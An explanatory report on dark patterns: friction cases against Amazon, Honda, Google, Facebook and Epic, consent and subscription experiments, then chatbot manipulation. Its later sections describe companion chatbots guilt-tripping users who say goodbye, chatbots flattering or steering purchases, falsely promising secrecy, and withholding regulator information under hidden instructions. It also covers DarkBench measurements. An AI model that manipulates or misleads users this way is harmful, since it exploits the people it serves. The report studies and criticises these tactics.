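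To hold the executives personally liable, the FTC had to prove that each had taken part in the unlawful practices or had authority to control them. It also had to prove that each knew about the misrepresentations, was recklessly indifferent to the truth, or suspected fraud and deliberately avoided finding out. It did not have to prove that they intended to defraud anyone. Chun ruled that Lindsay and Ghani would be personally liable for any violations by Amazon while they were responsible for Prime. They had been closely involved in the program and had repeatedly received reports of customers' problems, so their testimony that they hadn't meant to break the law made no difference. Chun left Grandinetti's liability to the jury because Prime did not report directly to Grandinetti until 2021.

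To win civil penalties, the FTC had to show that Amazon knew, or should have known, that its conduct was unlawful. Showing that Amazon's managers knew customers were struggling wouldn't have been enough, and a company can defend itself by showing that it misunderstood the law. The FTC pointed out that it had told Amazon about the investigation in 2021, and that an early submission from Amazon described Prime in language close to ROSCA's. Chun left this issue to the jury too.

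The same documents could be evidence on several issues. According to one, Iliad was meant to help Amazon keep more of the members who tried to cancel. Chun cited it as evidence both that Amazon knew it was breaking the law and that Iliad wasn't simple. The FTC didn't have to prove a motive to show that Iliad wasn't simple, but a jury might well doubt that a process designed to retain members was a simple way to cancel.

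### The $2.5 billion settlement

The jury never decided whether Iliad was simple, because the parties settled on 25 September, at the start of a trial that was supposed to last 30 days (Alston & Bird, 2025). Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and $1.5 billion to customers. The two executives covered by the settlement paid nothing but must comply with its terms for three years, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon Over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025).

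Some customers who joined through particular sign-up pages qualified for automatic refunds of up to $51. PBS News' *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations it duped customers* reported that Amazon also had to set up a claims process for more than 30 million people possibly affected by other problems, including difficulty cancelling. A company spokesman said Amazon and its executives had "always followed the law".

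The FTC announced that the settlement barred Amazon from using a button reading "No, I don't want Free Shipping" and required it to disclose Prime's price and renewal terms during sign-up. Customers must be able to cancel by the same method they used to join, and cancelling can't be difficult, costly or time-consuming. The terms don't set a maximum number of clicks, but they are more specific about the wording of the decline button.

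### Honda's two clicks

California's case against Honda was much simpler. The carmaker's websites used a tool from OneTrust to let visitors control cookies, and all the cookies were on by default. To turn off advertising cookies, a visitor had to click a switch and then click "Confirm My Choices". If the visitor came back, the tool showed an "Allow All" button that turned the cookies on again in one click.

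In its *Stipulated Final Order* (2025), the California Privacy Protection Agency treated that difference as enough to find that the tool failed to provide symmetry in choice. The agency didn't report how many people had given up, say that anyone had misunderstood the switch, or make a finding about Honda's motives. The tool matched an example in the regulations, which prohibit making an opt-out longer than the process for opting back in.

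Honda agreed to pay $632,500, but much of the order concerned other kinds of friction. To stop Honda selling or sharing their data, people had to fill in at least eight fields on a form, including their address and phone number, although the company generally needed only two pieces of information to find them in its database. The agency found that Honda required too much information from at least 119 people, wrongly denied at least 20 requests because it required people to verify their identity, and made at least 14 people confirm that they had authorized someone else to make a request for them.

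These 153 violations accounted for $382,500 of the fine. Kelley Drye's *CPPA Drives Home Enforcement Priorities in CCPA Settlement with Honda* calculated this as $2,500 per consumer, the maximum for unintentional violations. California law allows higher fines for intentional violations, so intent can affect the amount even when it doesn't affect liability. The order doesn't list a separate amount for the cookie tool, and the remaining $250,000 can't be attributed solely to the tool's extra click because Honda also couldn't produce the required contracts with its advertising vendors.

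A commentator in the National Law Review accepted that the agency had applied the law correctly but called the distinction between two clicks and one "absurd". He noted that someone who wanted to allow the cookies again had to reopen the tool, which was arguably another click. This is a fair criticism of the count, but it overlooks that advertising cookies were allowed by default, so a first-time visitor needed two clicks to refuse them and none to allow them.

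Honda did not admit liability, and no court reviewed the agency's reasoning. The company had to add a "Reject All" button and consult a user-experience designer to test its privacy request methods with users. The agency could find a violation by counting clicks, but it evidently thought Honda would need more than click counts to make its privacy choices easy to use.

Counting steps would not have revealed some of the violations in California's later 2025 decisions. In May the agency fined the clothing retailer Todd Snyder about $345,000, partly because its cookie pop-up vanished before visitors could use it, leaving them unable to opt out through the site's cookie controls for 40 days. In September it fined the farm-supplies chain Tractor Supply $1.35 million for violations that included an opt-out form that didn't stop tracking on its website. A person could complete such a form in very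 few steps and still be tracked, so an inspector has to check what happens after the last click as well as count the clicks before it.

### The French cookie fines

The CNIL announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook in January 2022. Visitors to google.fr, youtube.com and facebook.com could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them. The regulator gave both companies three months to offer users in France an equally simple way to refuse, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay.

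French law requires freely given consent for advertising cookies. The CNIL reasoned that people expect to reach a website quickly, so making refusal slower pushes them towards accepting. It therefore used the difference in clicks to show that consent wasn't free, whereas in Honda's case the difference itself violated a rule about symmetry. The CNIL did not have to find individual users who had accepted against their will, or prove that Google and Facebook had set out to pressure them.

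The CNIL also reasonably found Facebook's banner confusing, because people who wanted to refuse cookies had to go to a second screen and click a button labelled "Accept Cookies". Moving the button to the first screen would have reduced the number of clicks without making it clearer that the button could be used to refuse.

### Epic Games made buying too easy

The FTC's case against Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, was almost the reverse of its case against Amazon. In a complaint announced in December 2022, the agency alleged that a confusing button layout caused players to buy virtual items by accident. Players could be charged after a single press while trying to wake the game from sleep mode, or after hitting the button next to the one for previewing an item. Children could also buy the game's currency with a saved payment card without a parent's approval, until Epic changed this in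 2018.

The FTC had to show that Epic was charging people without their consent and that this was unfair. Epic's interface would have scored well on the number of steps alone, because buying took one press. Under the FTC Act, a practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and if its benefits don't outweigh the injury. That test concerns effects, so the FTC didn't have to prove intent.

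The FTC had evidence that Epic knew about the unwanted charges. It alleged that the company had ignored more than a million complaints about them, as well as warnings from its own employees. According to the complaint, Epic resisted adding a confirmation step because the extra friction would make some players reconsider their purchases, and it used internal testing to make the cancel and refund features harder to find. These allegations made it difficult to argue that the charges were an unavoidable side effect of a convenient design.

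Epic agreed to pay $245 million, which the FTC would use for refunds, and the agency finalized the order in March 2023. Under the order, the company can't charge players without their affirmative consent or lock the accounts of people who dispute charges. A separate settlement over children's privacy cost it another $275 million.

### When counting was enough

Honda's customers needed one more click to refuse than to allow, which was enough for a finding against Honda because California requires the two paths to be equal. Amazon's customers needed at least four more clicks to leave Prime than to join, but whether that broke the law would have had to go to a jury, because ROSCA requires cancellation to be simple.

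| Interface | What the regulator could observe | What else it had to show |
|---|---|---|
| Honda's cookie tool | Two clicks to turn advertising cookies off, one to turn them on | Nothing more under the symmetry rule |
| Google's and Facebook's banners | One click to accept, several to refuse | That the difference made consent less than free |
| Amazon's checkout | A payment page before the page with Prime's terms | Nothing more under the disclosure rule |
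| Amazon's Iliad process | Six clicks, four pages and fifteen options | That a reasonable customer would not find it simple |
| *Fortnite*'s purchase buttons | Purchases at a single press | Charges without consent, and unfair harm |

Where lawmakers or regulators had already decided that it was wrong to make one choice take more steps than another, counting the steps was enough to prove a violation. Otherwise, the FTC needed evidence of how people understood the interface or what had happened to them.

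In none of these cases was a chatbot the obstacle to cancelling. Amazon cited online chat in its defence as one of the other ways to cancel. If a company made customers argue with a chatbot before they could cancel, the FTC could still ask whether that was a simple mechanism under ROSCA. It could use transcripts instead of screenshots, and the company's instructions to the chatbot might serve the same purpose as the documents about Iliad. But the number of times a customer had to type "cancel" might vary with the chatbot's replies, so the agency couldn't establish the number of steps by going through the process once.

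## Does removing friction change what people choose?

Removing friction often changes what people choose. In one experiment, taking the "reject all" button off the first page of a consent pop-up raised acceptance by more than 20 percentage points. But wording and defaults can also have a large effect, which counting clicks doesn't measure. And making it easier to cancel a subscription does little for people who never get round to it.

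### One extra click

*Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues, 2020) tested the kind of design for which the CNIL later fined Google and Facebook. Forty people in the United States, most of them young and university-educated, installed a browser extension that added consent pop-ups to the websites they normally visited. Each person saw each version of the pop-up at least four times. Some versions had "accept all" and "reject all" on the first page. Others had only "accept all" there, so anyone who wanted to refuse had to open another page.

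Removing the reject button raised acceptance by 22 percentage points when the pop-up blocked the website (95 percent confidence interval, about 15 to 29 points) and by 23 points when the pop-up was a banner that people could ignore. The sample is small and unrepresentative, but the researchers argue that the participants should have coped with consent pop-ups better than most people.

Moving the button from the second page to the third would probably have added little to the 22-point effect, because in 93 percent of cases people never left the first page. Moving the button off the first page both hid it and added a click, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. Some participants felt that the pop-up had forced them to accept, although they could have refused on the next page. Refusing in Honda's cookie tool also took one more click, on a "Confirm My Choices" button, but an extra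 click that people can see coming may put off far fewer of them.

Nouwens and colleagues also found that acceptance can change a lot even when the number of clicks stays the same. In another experiment, they added details to the first page of the pop-up and left the "accept all" button where it was, so accepting took one click in every version. Acceptance fell by 9 points when the page listed the purposes of the tracking, by 20 when it listed the companies that would receive the data, and by 12 when it listed both. Some of the company names were gibberish, which may have put people off.

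Much larger experiments, with over 80,000 users, also found strong effects from features other than steps. These features included highlighting one option and preselecting options, according to *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of research on the GDPR.

### Mild and aggressive dark patterns

Companies often use several dark patterns at once. Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, tested such combinations on about 2,000 American adults. After a survey about privacy, they offered participants identity-theft protection that was free at first and then cost a monthly fee. Participants believed their own money was at stake, though nobody paid.

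| Version | What participants saw | Share who accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A plain choice between accepting and declining | 11.3 percent |
| Mild | "Accept" marked as recommended, no way to decline on the first screen, and wording that made declining sound careless | 25.8 percent |
| Aggressive | The same obstacles, then pages about identity theft that participants had to wait through, and a confusing final question | 41.9 percent |

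The mild dark patterns more than doubled acceptance, and the aggressive ones nearly quadrupled it. Among people shown dark patterns, the price of the service made no real difference to whether they accepted it. This is a better sign of manipulation than the acceptance rates alone, because people weighing up the offer should have cared about the price.

These results don't show which pattern increased acceptance, so Luguri and Strahilevitz ran another experiment, with nearly 4,000 people, to test individual patterns. Hiding important information, asking trick questions and obstructing refusal were especially effective. Loaded wording and claims about what other customers had chosen were moderately effective. Telling people that they must act now did not increase acceptance.

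Obstruction is the only one of the most effective patterns that has to add steps. A trick question can get people to sign up by mistake even when "yes" and "no" each take one click. An inspector who compared only the number of steps needed for each answer would catch the obstruction but miss the trick question.

### Customers who never try to cancel

With a subscription, the company keeps earning money when the customer does nothing. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) estimated how much by studying what happened when banks replaced customers' payment cards. A customer with a new card usually has to enter its details to keep a subscription, so doing nothing leads to cancellation instead of renewal. Across about 635,000 subscriptions to ten popular US services, the share of original subscribers still paying fell by about 8 percentage points a month around the time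 of the replacement, compared with 2 points in other months.

Some of those who left had presumably stopped wanting the service earlier but hadn't cancelled. Einav and colleagues modelled two possible reasons. In both models, *v* is the service's value to a customer in a given month, minus its price, and it drifts up or down over time.

- **Inattention:** Customers would cancel as soon as *v* fell below zero, but they only think about the subscription in some months, with probability λ. When the card changes, λ rises to 1 for that month. The average estimate of λ was 0.18, which means that customers make an active decision about once every five or six months.
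- **Switching costs:** Customers think about the subscription every month, but cancelling takes effort worth κ to them, so they cancel only when *v* falls below −κ. When the card changes, the effort falls on those who want to stay, and they renew only if *v* is above κ.

Sellers' revenue was higher with this inertia than without it, by an average of 87 percent in the inattention model and 120 percent in the switching-cost model. The increase varied widely by service. In the inattention model, it was 14 percent for one service and 230 percent for another.

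A click-to-cancel rule can reduce κ, but it can't help people who have forgotten that they are paying. The two models fit the data about equally well, so the card records don't show which problem is bigger. Einav and colleagues think it is probably inattention, though they call their evidence circumstantial. They estimate that making customers actively renew every six months would remove 45 to 48 percent of the extra revenue, depending on the model. Active renewal would add friction for customers who want to stay, and a rule that compares the steps for joining and leaving wouldn't require it.

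These estimates treat the group of original subscribers as fixed, but some people may refuse to subscribe because they know they'll forget to cancel. *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia* (Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain, 2026) tested this on 1.4 million readers who reached a European newspaper's paywall. The researchers randomly offered each reader a trial that either renewed automatically or ended unless the reader renewed it. The trials lasted two or four weeks and were either free or cost €0.99.

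Readers who got the automatic-renewal offer were 35 percent less likely to take any subscription during the promotional period. Among those who accepted it and went on to pay full price, someone who no longer wanted the subscription had an 85 percent chance of not cancelling in any given month, which is close to what Einav and colleagues found with quite different data. These subscribers hardly used the newspaper's website. The newspaper gained in the short term, but over 20 months automatic renewal left it with 23 percent fewer subscribers in total.

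So a company can profit greatly from its existing customers' inertia and still lose by offering automatic renewal, if enough people anticipate that inertia. The newspaper's readers could anticipate it because renewal was part of the offer. People joining Amazon Prime would have found it harder to anticipate Iliad, which they would see only when they tried to leave.

Neither study varied the number of clicks needed to cancel, so neither directly measures what a click-to-cancel rule would do. The American rules provide little evidence so far, because the FTC's cancellation requirements never took effect and New York City's rule took effect only in October 2026.

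### How websites responded to the cookie rules

In September 2019, Nouwens and colleagues examined how 680 popular UK websites that used common consent tools had responded to cookie rules. Only 12.6 percent had a "reject all" button that took no more clicks than "accept all", and half had no "reject all" button.

Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, replayed archived copies of 11,364 European websites from 2018 to 2024. Among the 2,479 where they found a banner throughout, the share that let visitors both accept and reject cookies rose from 3 to 31 percent. In France, about 16 percent more websites complied by March 2022, soon after the CNIL announced its fines against Google and Facebook, and a further 22 percent complied by September. The researchers saw no similar jump after the CNIL published its recommendation in 2020 or after the grace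 period ended in March 2021.

This suggests that French websites responded more to the fines than to the guidance, but the comparison covers only 81 websites, and one of the researchers works for the CNIL. Across countries, compliance was more strongly correlated with having official guidance (0.62) than with the number of enforcement cases (0.42). Countries that publish guidance may differ in other ways, so neither correlation shows what caused the change. The cross-country figures also count a reject option on any page of the banner, so a website that added its first reject button on the second page would count as having improved, though it would still fail a symmetry test.

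*ConsentDiff at Scale* (2025) checked 2,400 websites monthly for nine months. After enforcement, "reject all" buttons became 9.3 percentage points more common and pre-ticked boxes 4.8 points less common.

These studies measure what websites offered, so they don't show whether visitors refused more often as a result. The 22-point effect in the 2020 experiment gives some reason to think they did, but many websites paired the new button with other kinds of pressure. *Senseful Consense* (2026) cites research on the 500 most popular German websites, where 86 percent of the banners with a reject option used visual nudging to encourage acceptance. *When the Abyss Looks Back* (2026) found that websites introduced new dark patterns when they updated their banners to comply with the rules. Withdrawing consent was still difficult on 57 percent of the EU websites in that study.

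According to *Using Salient Object Detection to Identify Manipulative Cookie Banners that Circumvent GDPR* (2025), most websites comply quickly once a ruling addresses a specific design, but questionable designs can become popular when no ruling addresses them. Cookie paywalls, which typically make visitors pay or accept tracking, appeared on 6.3 percent of the EU websites it examined, up from 0.7 percent in the first study of such paywalls. As more websites make accepting and refusing tracking take the same number of clicks, click counts become less useful for identifying which websites still pressure visitors.

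### Do people notice and object?

In *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?*, Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues describe a common objection to laws against dark patterns, that motivated consumers can protect themselves. The newspaper experiment gives this some support. Miller and colleagues estimate that 83 to 92 percent of the readers who were prone to inertia knew they were, and many avoided the offer that would have exploited their inertia.

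But people have to recognize a tactic to avoid it. In the identity-theft experiment, the mild version more than doubled sales without provoking the strong backlash that the aggressive version did. Less educated participants were more susceptible to the mild version. A company that wanted to avoid trouble could reasonably choose the mild version and accept fewer sales. A regulator that waited for complaints would probably hear about the aggressive version first.

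People may also be unhappy with choices they didn't object to at the time. When Nouwens and colleagues showed participants a chart of their answers to the pop-ups, 11 disagreed at least somewhat that these reflected their ideal preferences, and another 11 agreed only somewhat. The most common explanation was the design of the pop-ups, including how often they appeared and how they got in the way, neither of which an equal pair of buttons would fix.

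### Why a click count can still be a good legal trigger

A click count is easy to apply consistently, but it says little about how much a design manipulated any particular person.

In the pop-up experiment, one participant always refused, however much effort it took. Four always accepted, because they were apathetic about privacy and wanted the window to go away. The missing reject button didn't affect these five people's answers, but it changed enough of the other participants' answers to raise acceptance by 22 points. A regulator can justify banning the design without identifying whom it swayed, because the design increases acceptance on average and websites rarely have a good reason to make refusal take longer. If the ban occasionally covers a harmless banner, the website can comply by adding a reject button.

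The count is much less useful for ranking designs or calculating compensation. If most people give up at the first page, a three-click refusal isn't necessarily worse than a two-click one, and a trick question may be worse than both even when accepting and refusing take the same number of clicks. To estimate how many people a design affected, a regulator would need something like the experiments above.

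## How can a chatbot manipulate someone without adding a click?

A chatbot can make someone feel guilty for leaving, or fail to mention the option they would have chosen. Neither adds a step, so counting clicks would not detect either one. Experiments have shown that some of these tactics work, but the only evidence for others is documented examples.

### Pressure at the goodbye

Suppose someone using a companion app, where a chatbot plays a friend or partner, types "I should get some sleep." The chatbot replies, "Already? There's something I was going to tell you." Closing the app still takes the same swipe, but leaving now feels a little rude, and the user won't find out what the chatbot was going to say.

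*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports that some people say goodbye to chatbots even though they could just close the app. In three sets of conversations, between 11.5 and 23.2 percent included a farewell. Longer conversations were more likely to include one, so a tactic that depends on farewells would reach heavy users more often than casual ones.

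The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, played the user for four exchanges, then sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now." They collected 200 replies from each app and sorted them by tactic. They judged 59 percent of PolyBuzz's replies manipulative, 57 percent of Talkie's, 31 percent of Replika's, 26.5 percent of Character.ai's and 13.5 percent of Chai's. They found none from Flourish, a wellness app that operates as a public benefit corporation. The paper's main figure of 37 percent is the average for the other five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31 percent.

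These figures depend on some debatable choices. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon, which a friend might also do. On three of the apps, the researchers picked popular characters at random, but someone who chooses to talk to a possessive vampire character may enjoy being told not to go. A language model played the user, so the test measures how often such replies appear but not whether real users mind them.

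De Freitas and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,161 American adults to find out whether the replies work. Each person chatted for 15 minutes with a chatbot called Jessie. A pop-up then told them to say goodbye, and they picked one of three farewells. Jessie answered with either a plain goodbye or one of five manipulative replies, assigned at random. Participants could then press an "End Conversation" button or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

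| Tactic | Example from the experiment | Share of manipulative replies in the app test | Average time spent after the reply | Average messages sent after the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34 percent | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21 percent | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
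| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave?" | 20 percent | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 16 percent | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13 percent | 63 seconds | 1.6 |

All five tactics kept people chatting for longer. The most effective reply added about 80 seconds and three messages. The paper reports that the tactics increased engagement by up to 14 times, but that figure is so large mainly because people who got a plain goodbye hardly wrote anything more.

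Some of that extra engagement came from people trying to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants had written at least one more message, and in 75 percent of them the participant repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite. One person reassured a chatbot that kept pleading, "You have been more than enough." But about a third of those who met the restraint tactic reacted negatively. Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" reply, but enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. Anger led people to write more without keeping them there longer.

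The "one more thing" reply was the most effective, and only 4 percent of the people whose conversations the researchers read reacted negatively to it. In a later experiment, needy and coercive replies did the most to make people feel manipulated and want to quit the app. A company could therefore drop those replies, keep "one more thing" and receive few complaints. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, mild dark patterns on screens also worked without much backlash.

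One weakness of the experiment is that the participants hadn't decided to leave. The researchers told them to say goodbye, and some may have been happy to keep talking. The results show that a reply can prolong a conversation, but it may be harder to prolong one with someone who needs to leave. The experiment also didn't involve a purchase or a subscription, so it can't show whether the same replies would stop people cancelling one.

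### Which patterns have an equivalent on a screen?

Goodbyes are one case among many. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a report for the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, lists 37 dark patterns that could appear in chatbots. The researchers gathered patterns from earlier research on websites, games and other technology, kept those that could apply to chatbots, and looked for examples in products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Replika.

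The report doesn't measure how common the patterns are, and some may not exist yet. For example, the researchers had no evidence of companies targeting chatbot users at vulnerable moments, or of chatbots making people pay to avoid losing something they already had. They group the patterns into five areas, most of which include both patterns an inspector could see on a screen and patterns that occur only in the conversation.

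| Area | On a screen | In the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data and memory (9 patterns) | The service saves every chat by default | The chatbot promises to keep a secret that staff may be able to read |
| Misleading information (8) | One button is much more prominent than the other | The chatbot gives a one-sided answer or invents facts |
| Engagement (4) | The app rewards people for logging in every day | The chatbot ends an answer with a teaser for the next one |
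| False social and emotional connection (7) | The companion has a cute or sexualized avatar | The chatbot flatters users or claims to have watched a film |
| Monetization (9) | The price plans are hard to compare | The chatbot recommends a product without disclosing that it is an advertisement |

About half of the 37 patterns involve settings, buttons, pictures or prices, which an inspector can examine much as they would on a website. Even a ChatGPT pop-up that suggested taking a break had a large black button for "keep chatting" and made the option to leave look like ordinary text.

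Most of the others are familiar tactics that a chatbot can carry out in words. Confirmshaming used to need a button, but a chatbot can write the same thing after the user refuses. The very few with no close equivalent on a screen include sycophancy, which means agreeing with users to seem likeable or helpful, and pretending to have feelings or experiences. A fixed page also can't easily adapt an emotional appeal to what one person has disclosed, although websites do personalize their offers. Another inspector might reasonably group a few of the patterns differently.

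Joshi and colleagues accept that training can produce such behaviour without anyone planning it, but argue that differences between products show that companies' design choices matter. The test of companion apps supports this, since the share of manipulative replies ranged from none to 59 percent across the apps.

### Flattery and framing

Suppose a customer of the video service tells its chatbot, "Money's tight, but I'm thinking of paying for the whole year." The chatbot replies, "That's really smart. You obviously know how to plan ahead." The customer suggested the annual plan, and the chatbot hasn't lied about it. But a helpful shop assistant might have asked whether someone short of money should pay for twelve months at once.

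Agreement can do more damage in a long conversation. Joshi and colleagues describe a man whose chatbot reportedly convinced him that he had discovered a mathematical formula that could change the world. The delusion lasted for weeks. The company gained little except more use of its product, so this is a less obvious dark pattern than a chatbot that flatters someone into a purchase, but it could still count as manipulation under an effect-based definition.

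A chatbot can also steer people by how it words a choice. If a customer asks which plan to get, the chatbot might answer, "Most families love Premium. There's also Basic, if you don't mind missing out." The customer can choose either plan by typing one word, so both options take the same number of steps. On a web page, a designer might make the Premium button bigger, which an inspector could measure.

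A chatbot may steer people this way without being told to sell anything. Joshi and colleagues cite research suggesting that a common training method, which rewards models for answers that people rate highly, can encourage models to recommend products despite negative or uncertain information about them.

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial of deliberate steering with 233 people. Participants talked to one of three AI agents about financial decisions, such as what to buy, and emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict. One agent aimed to benefit the user, another had a hidden goal of influencing them, and the third had a hidden goal and a set of psychological tactics for achieving it.

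In the financial decisions, about 60 percent of the people who talked to either manipulative agent shifted towards harmful options, compared with 36 percent of those who talked to the neutral one. In the emotional decisions, the figures were about 42 and 13 percent.

The tactics made no noticeable difference, so a company could tell its chatbot to push the expensive plan and leave the method to the model. An inspector who searched the instructions for tricks wouldn't find any. More than a third of the neutral agent's users also shifted towards harmful financial options, so a bad decision after a chat isn't enough to show that the chatbot manipulated anyone.

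### Inviting people to disclose more

Someone pastes a blood test result into a chatbot and asks whether it is normal. The chatbot explains the result and adds, "I could be more precise if you told me about your medication and family history." The user has no form to fill in and can ignore the suggestion. But a worried person may well answer, and the company may keep what they write.

Joshi and colleagues found milder versions of this in their own tests. When they asked about furniture, both ChatGPT and Claude asked for the room's dimensions, the furniture already in it and the budget. They classify this as "Privacy Zuckering", which means getting people to share more than they intended. The label seems harsh, because it is hard to recommend a sofa without knowing the size of the room, and the researchers accept that such questions can be helpful. A rule against follow-up questions would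 make chatbots less useful.

Their test of Meta AI gave a clearer result. They told the chatbot they had a secret, and it replied that the secret was "safe with me". When they asked it to promise, it wrote, "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul." Contractors for Meta have reportedly read users' intimate chats with the company's AI. An inspector can check a promise of secrecy against what the company does with the data, without having to decide how much curiosity is too much.

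People may also be worse at spotting some of these tactics in a conversation. In 2026, researchers in Vienna compared the same dark patterns on screens and in chat. The effect depended on the pattern, so chat doesn't automatically make a trick more powerful. But people noticed forced data collection less often in chat. This may be because a chatbot's question looks like part of the conversation, while a compulsory box on a form looks like a demand.

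### Trying again after a refusal

When a customer asks the video service's chatbot to cancel, it might offer three months at half price. The customer types, "No thanks, just cancel." The chatbot replies, "Of course. You mentioned that your daughter loves the dinosaur series. Did you know it's back on Friday?"

This is a retention attempt. If the chatbot won't cancel until the customer refuses again, an inspector could count the extra messages. But the chatbot could also cancel immediately, then mention the dinosaurs and add, "Reply 'yes' if you'd like to undo this." A rule about how many messages it takes to cancel wouldn't apply to that persuasion, because it would come after the customer had already left in one step.

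Websites repeat their offers too, but a chatbot can also use the customer's own reason for leaving and try another approach if the first fails. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that reminds users of times they said they were lonely.

The reminder can also look like affection. According to a complaint that Joshi and colleagues cite, Replika sent a user blurred "romantic selfies" that required a paid upgrade to view. When the user couldn't open them, the chatbot answered, "No worries! Maybe someday we'll upgrade to the pro version together."

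### Leaving out an option

A customer tells the video service's chatbot that they will be abroad for three months and don't want to pay while they're away. The service lets people pause their subscriptions for free, but the chatbot replies, "You can cancel, though you'd lose your watch history, or you can switch to our cheaper plan." Both statements are true, but the customer picks the cheaper plan without learning that they could have paused their subscription.

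WhatsApp's support chatbot may have made a more important omission by not recommending a regulator. In October 2026, Redact, a company that sells software for deleting old posts and messages, found instructions for an AI in the code of WhatsApp's help pages. Redact's founder described them in Saltman (2026), *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*, and WIRED reported the findings the same day.

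One instruction concerned people who want to delete their WhatsApp accounts but have lost their phone or number. They can't delete the account themselves, because deletion works only in the app on their main phone. According to the visible help page, WhatsApp would delete a deactivated account after 30 days and generally delete an inactive one after 120 days, or 365 days in the United States.

The hidden text instructed the chatbot to give the same waiting periods and added, "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." It also barred the chatbot from suggesting that WhatsApp could delete the account manually, or that the user could try another phone with an active number. The instruction about manual deletion may simply have been meant to prevent a false promise.

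If someone mentioned lawyers, lawsuits or courts, a separate instruction barred the chatbot from citing or interpreting privacy laws such as the GDPR, even if the user brought up those laws. Yet WhatsApp tells users in its own privacy policy for Europe that they can complain to the Irish Data Protection Commission or another competent authority, as The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) pointed out.

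WhatsApp, which Meta owns, told WIRED that the instructions were for its support chatbot and that it had fixed the bug that made them appear in the pages. According to Saltman, a spokesperson said the company wanted its support chatbots to focus on advice about WhatsApp and "not to offer legal advice".

That is a reasonable defence of the instruction about lawsuits, since a support chatbot could easily get the law wrong, but a weaker defence of the one about the regulator. Cornelißen (2026), in *WhatsApp-Bot sollte Aufsicht verschweigen*, objects that telling people a regulator exists isn't legal advice. WhatsApp could have let the chatbot repeat the sentence from its privacy policy and still stopped it from discussing anyone's case.

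Redact sells a product to people who want to delete their data, so it had a commercial interest in the story. It read all 545 pages linked from WhatsApp's help centre and found 102 hidden blocks of text on 80 of them. Most were routine, and at least one protected users with an instruction that the chatbot never suggest entering a false age.

More importantly, nobody has shown that the chatbot followed the instructions. The Hacker News noted that Redact had read the instructions but not the chatbot's answers. WhatsApp had removed the hidden text from its pages by 18 October, but that doesn't show whether WhatsApp changed what the chatbot receives.

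If the chatbot did obey, it obstructed people by omission. A person who was locked out would have asked one question and received one answer, with no extra steps to count. An inspector reading the transcript would have seen a polite, accurate explanation of the waiting periods, and would have noticed that the right to complain was missing only if they already knew about it.

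## How well can manipulation in conversation be measured?

Researchers can measure how often a chatbot uses manipulative tactics and how far a conversation changes what people believe or choose. These measurements are good enough for comparing chatbots or deciding which transcripts a person should read, but not yet reliable enough to settle whether a particular reply was manipulative.

### Tactics and effects

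In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) call the frequency of a model's manipulative tactics its "propensity" and the resulting change in people its "efficacy". Researchers can measure propensity without human participants by sending prompts to a model and labeling the replies. Measuring efficacy requires an experiment with a comparison group, because people also change their minds for other reasons.

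A chatbot can score high on propensity and low on efficacy, for example if it tells every customer that an offer ends tonight and nobody believes it. In the test of companion apps, the most common tactic was not the one that kept people chatting longest. A large effect doesn't prove manipulation, because good advice also changes people's minds.

### DarkBench

Kran, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DarkBench*, measured propensity in four steps:

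1. They defined six categories of dark pattern and wrote prompts meant to provoke each one.
2. They had language models write more prompts in the same style and reviewed the results, which gave them 660.
3. They sent each prompt once to 14 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Mistral, and collected 9,240 replies.
4. They had three of those models judge whether each reply contained the pattern.

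| Category | What a typical prompt does | What counts as the pattern | Share of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Asks for a strong opinion to be rephrased | The chatbot changes the meaning | 79 percent |
| User retention | Asks the chatbot to be a friend | The chatbot fosters a sense of friendship | 77 percent |
| Harmful generation | Asks for an essay praising starvation diets | The chatbot writes it | 55 percent |
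| Anthropomorphization | Asks whether the chatbot is empathetic | The chatbot presents itself as a person | 35 percent |
| Brand bias | Asks which chatbot is best | The chatbot favours its own maker | 29 percent |
| Sycophancy | Suggests that the Earth is flat | The chatbot is untruthful in order to agree | 13 percent |

The average rate was 48 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest, at 30 percent, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B had the highest, at 61 percent.

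These rates don't apply to ordinary conversations, because the prompts were designed to provoke bad behavior. Some of the categories also don't fit the idea of manipulation well. A chatbot that writes the starvation essay does something harmful, but it does what the user asked. One that softens "news outlets are obsolete" to "news outlets are less relevant" changes the user's meaning, but with no obvious benefit to the company.

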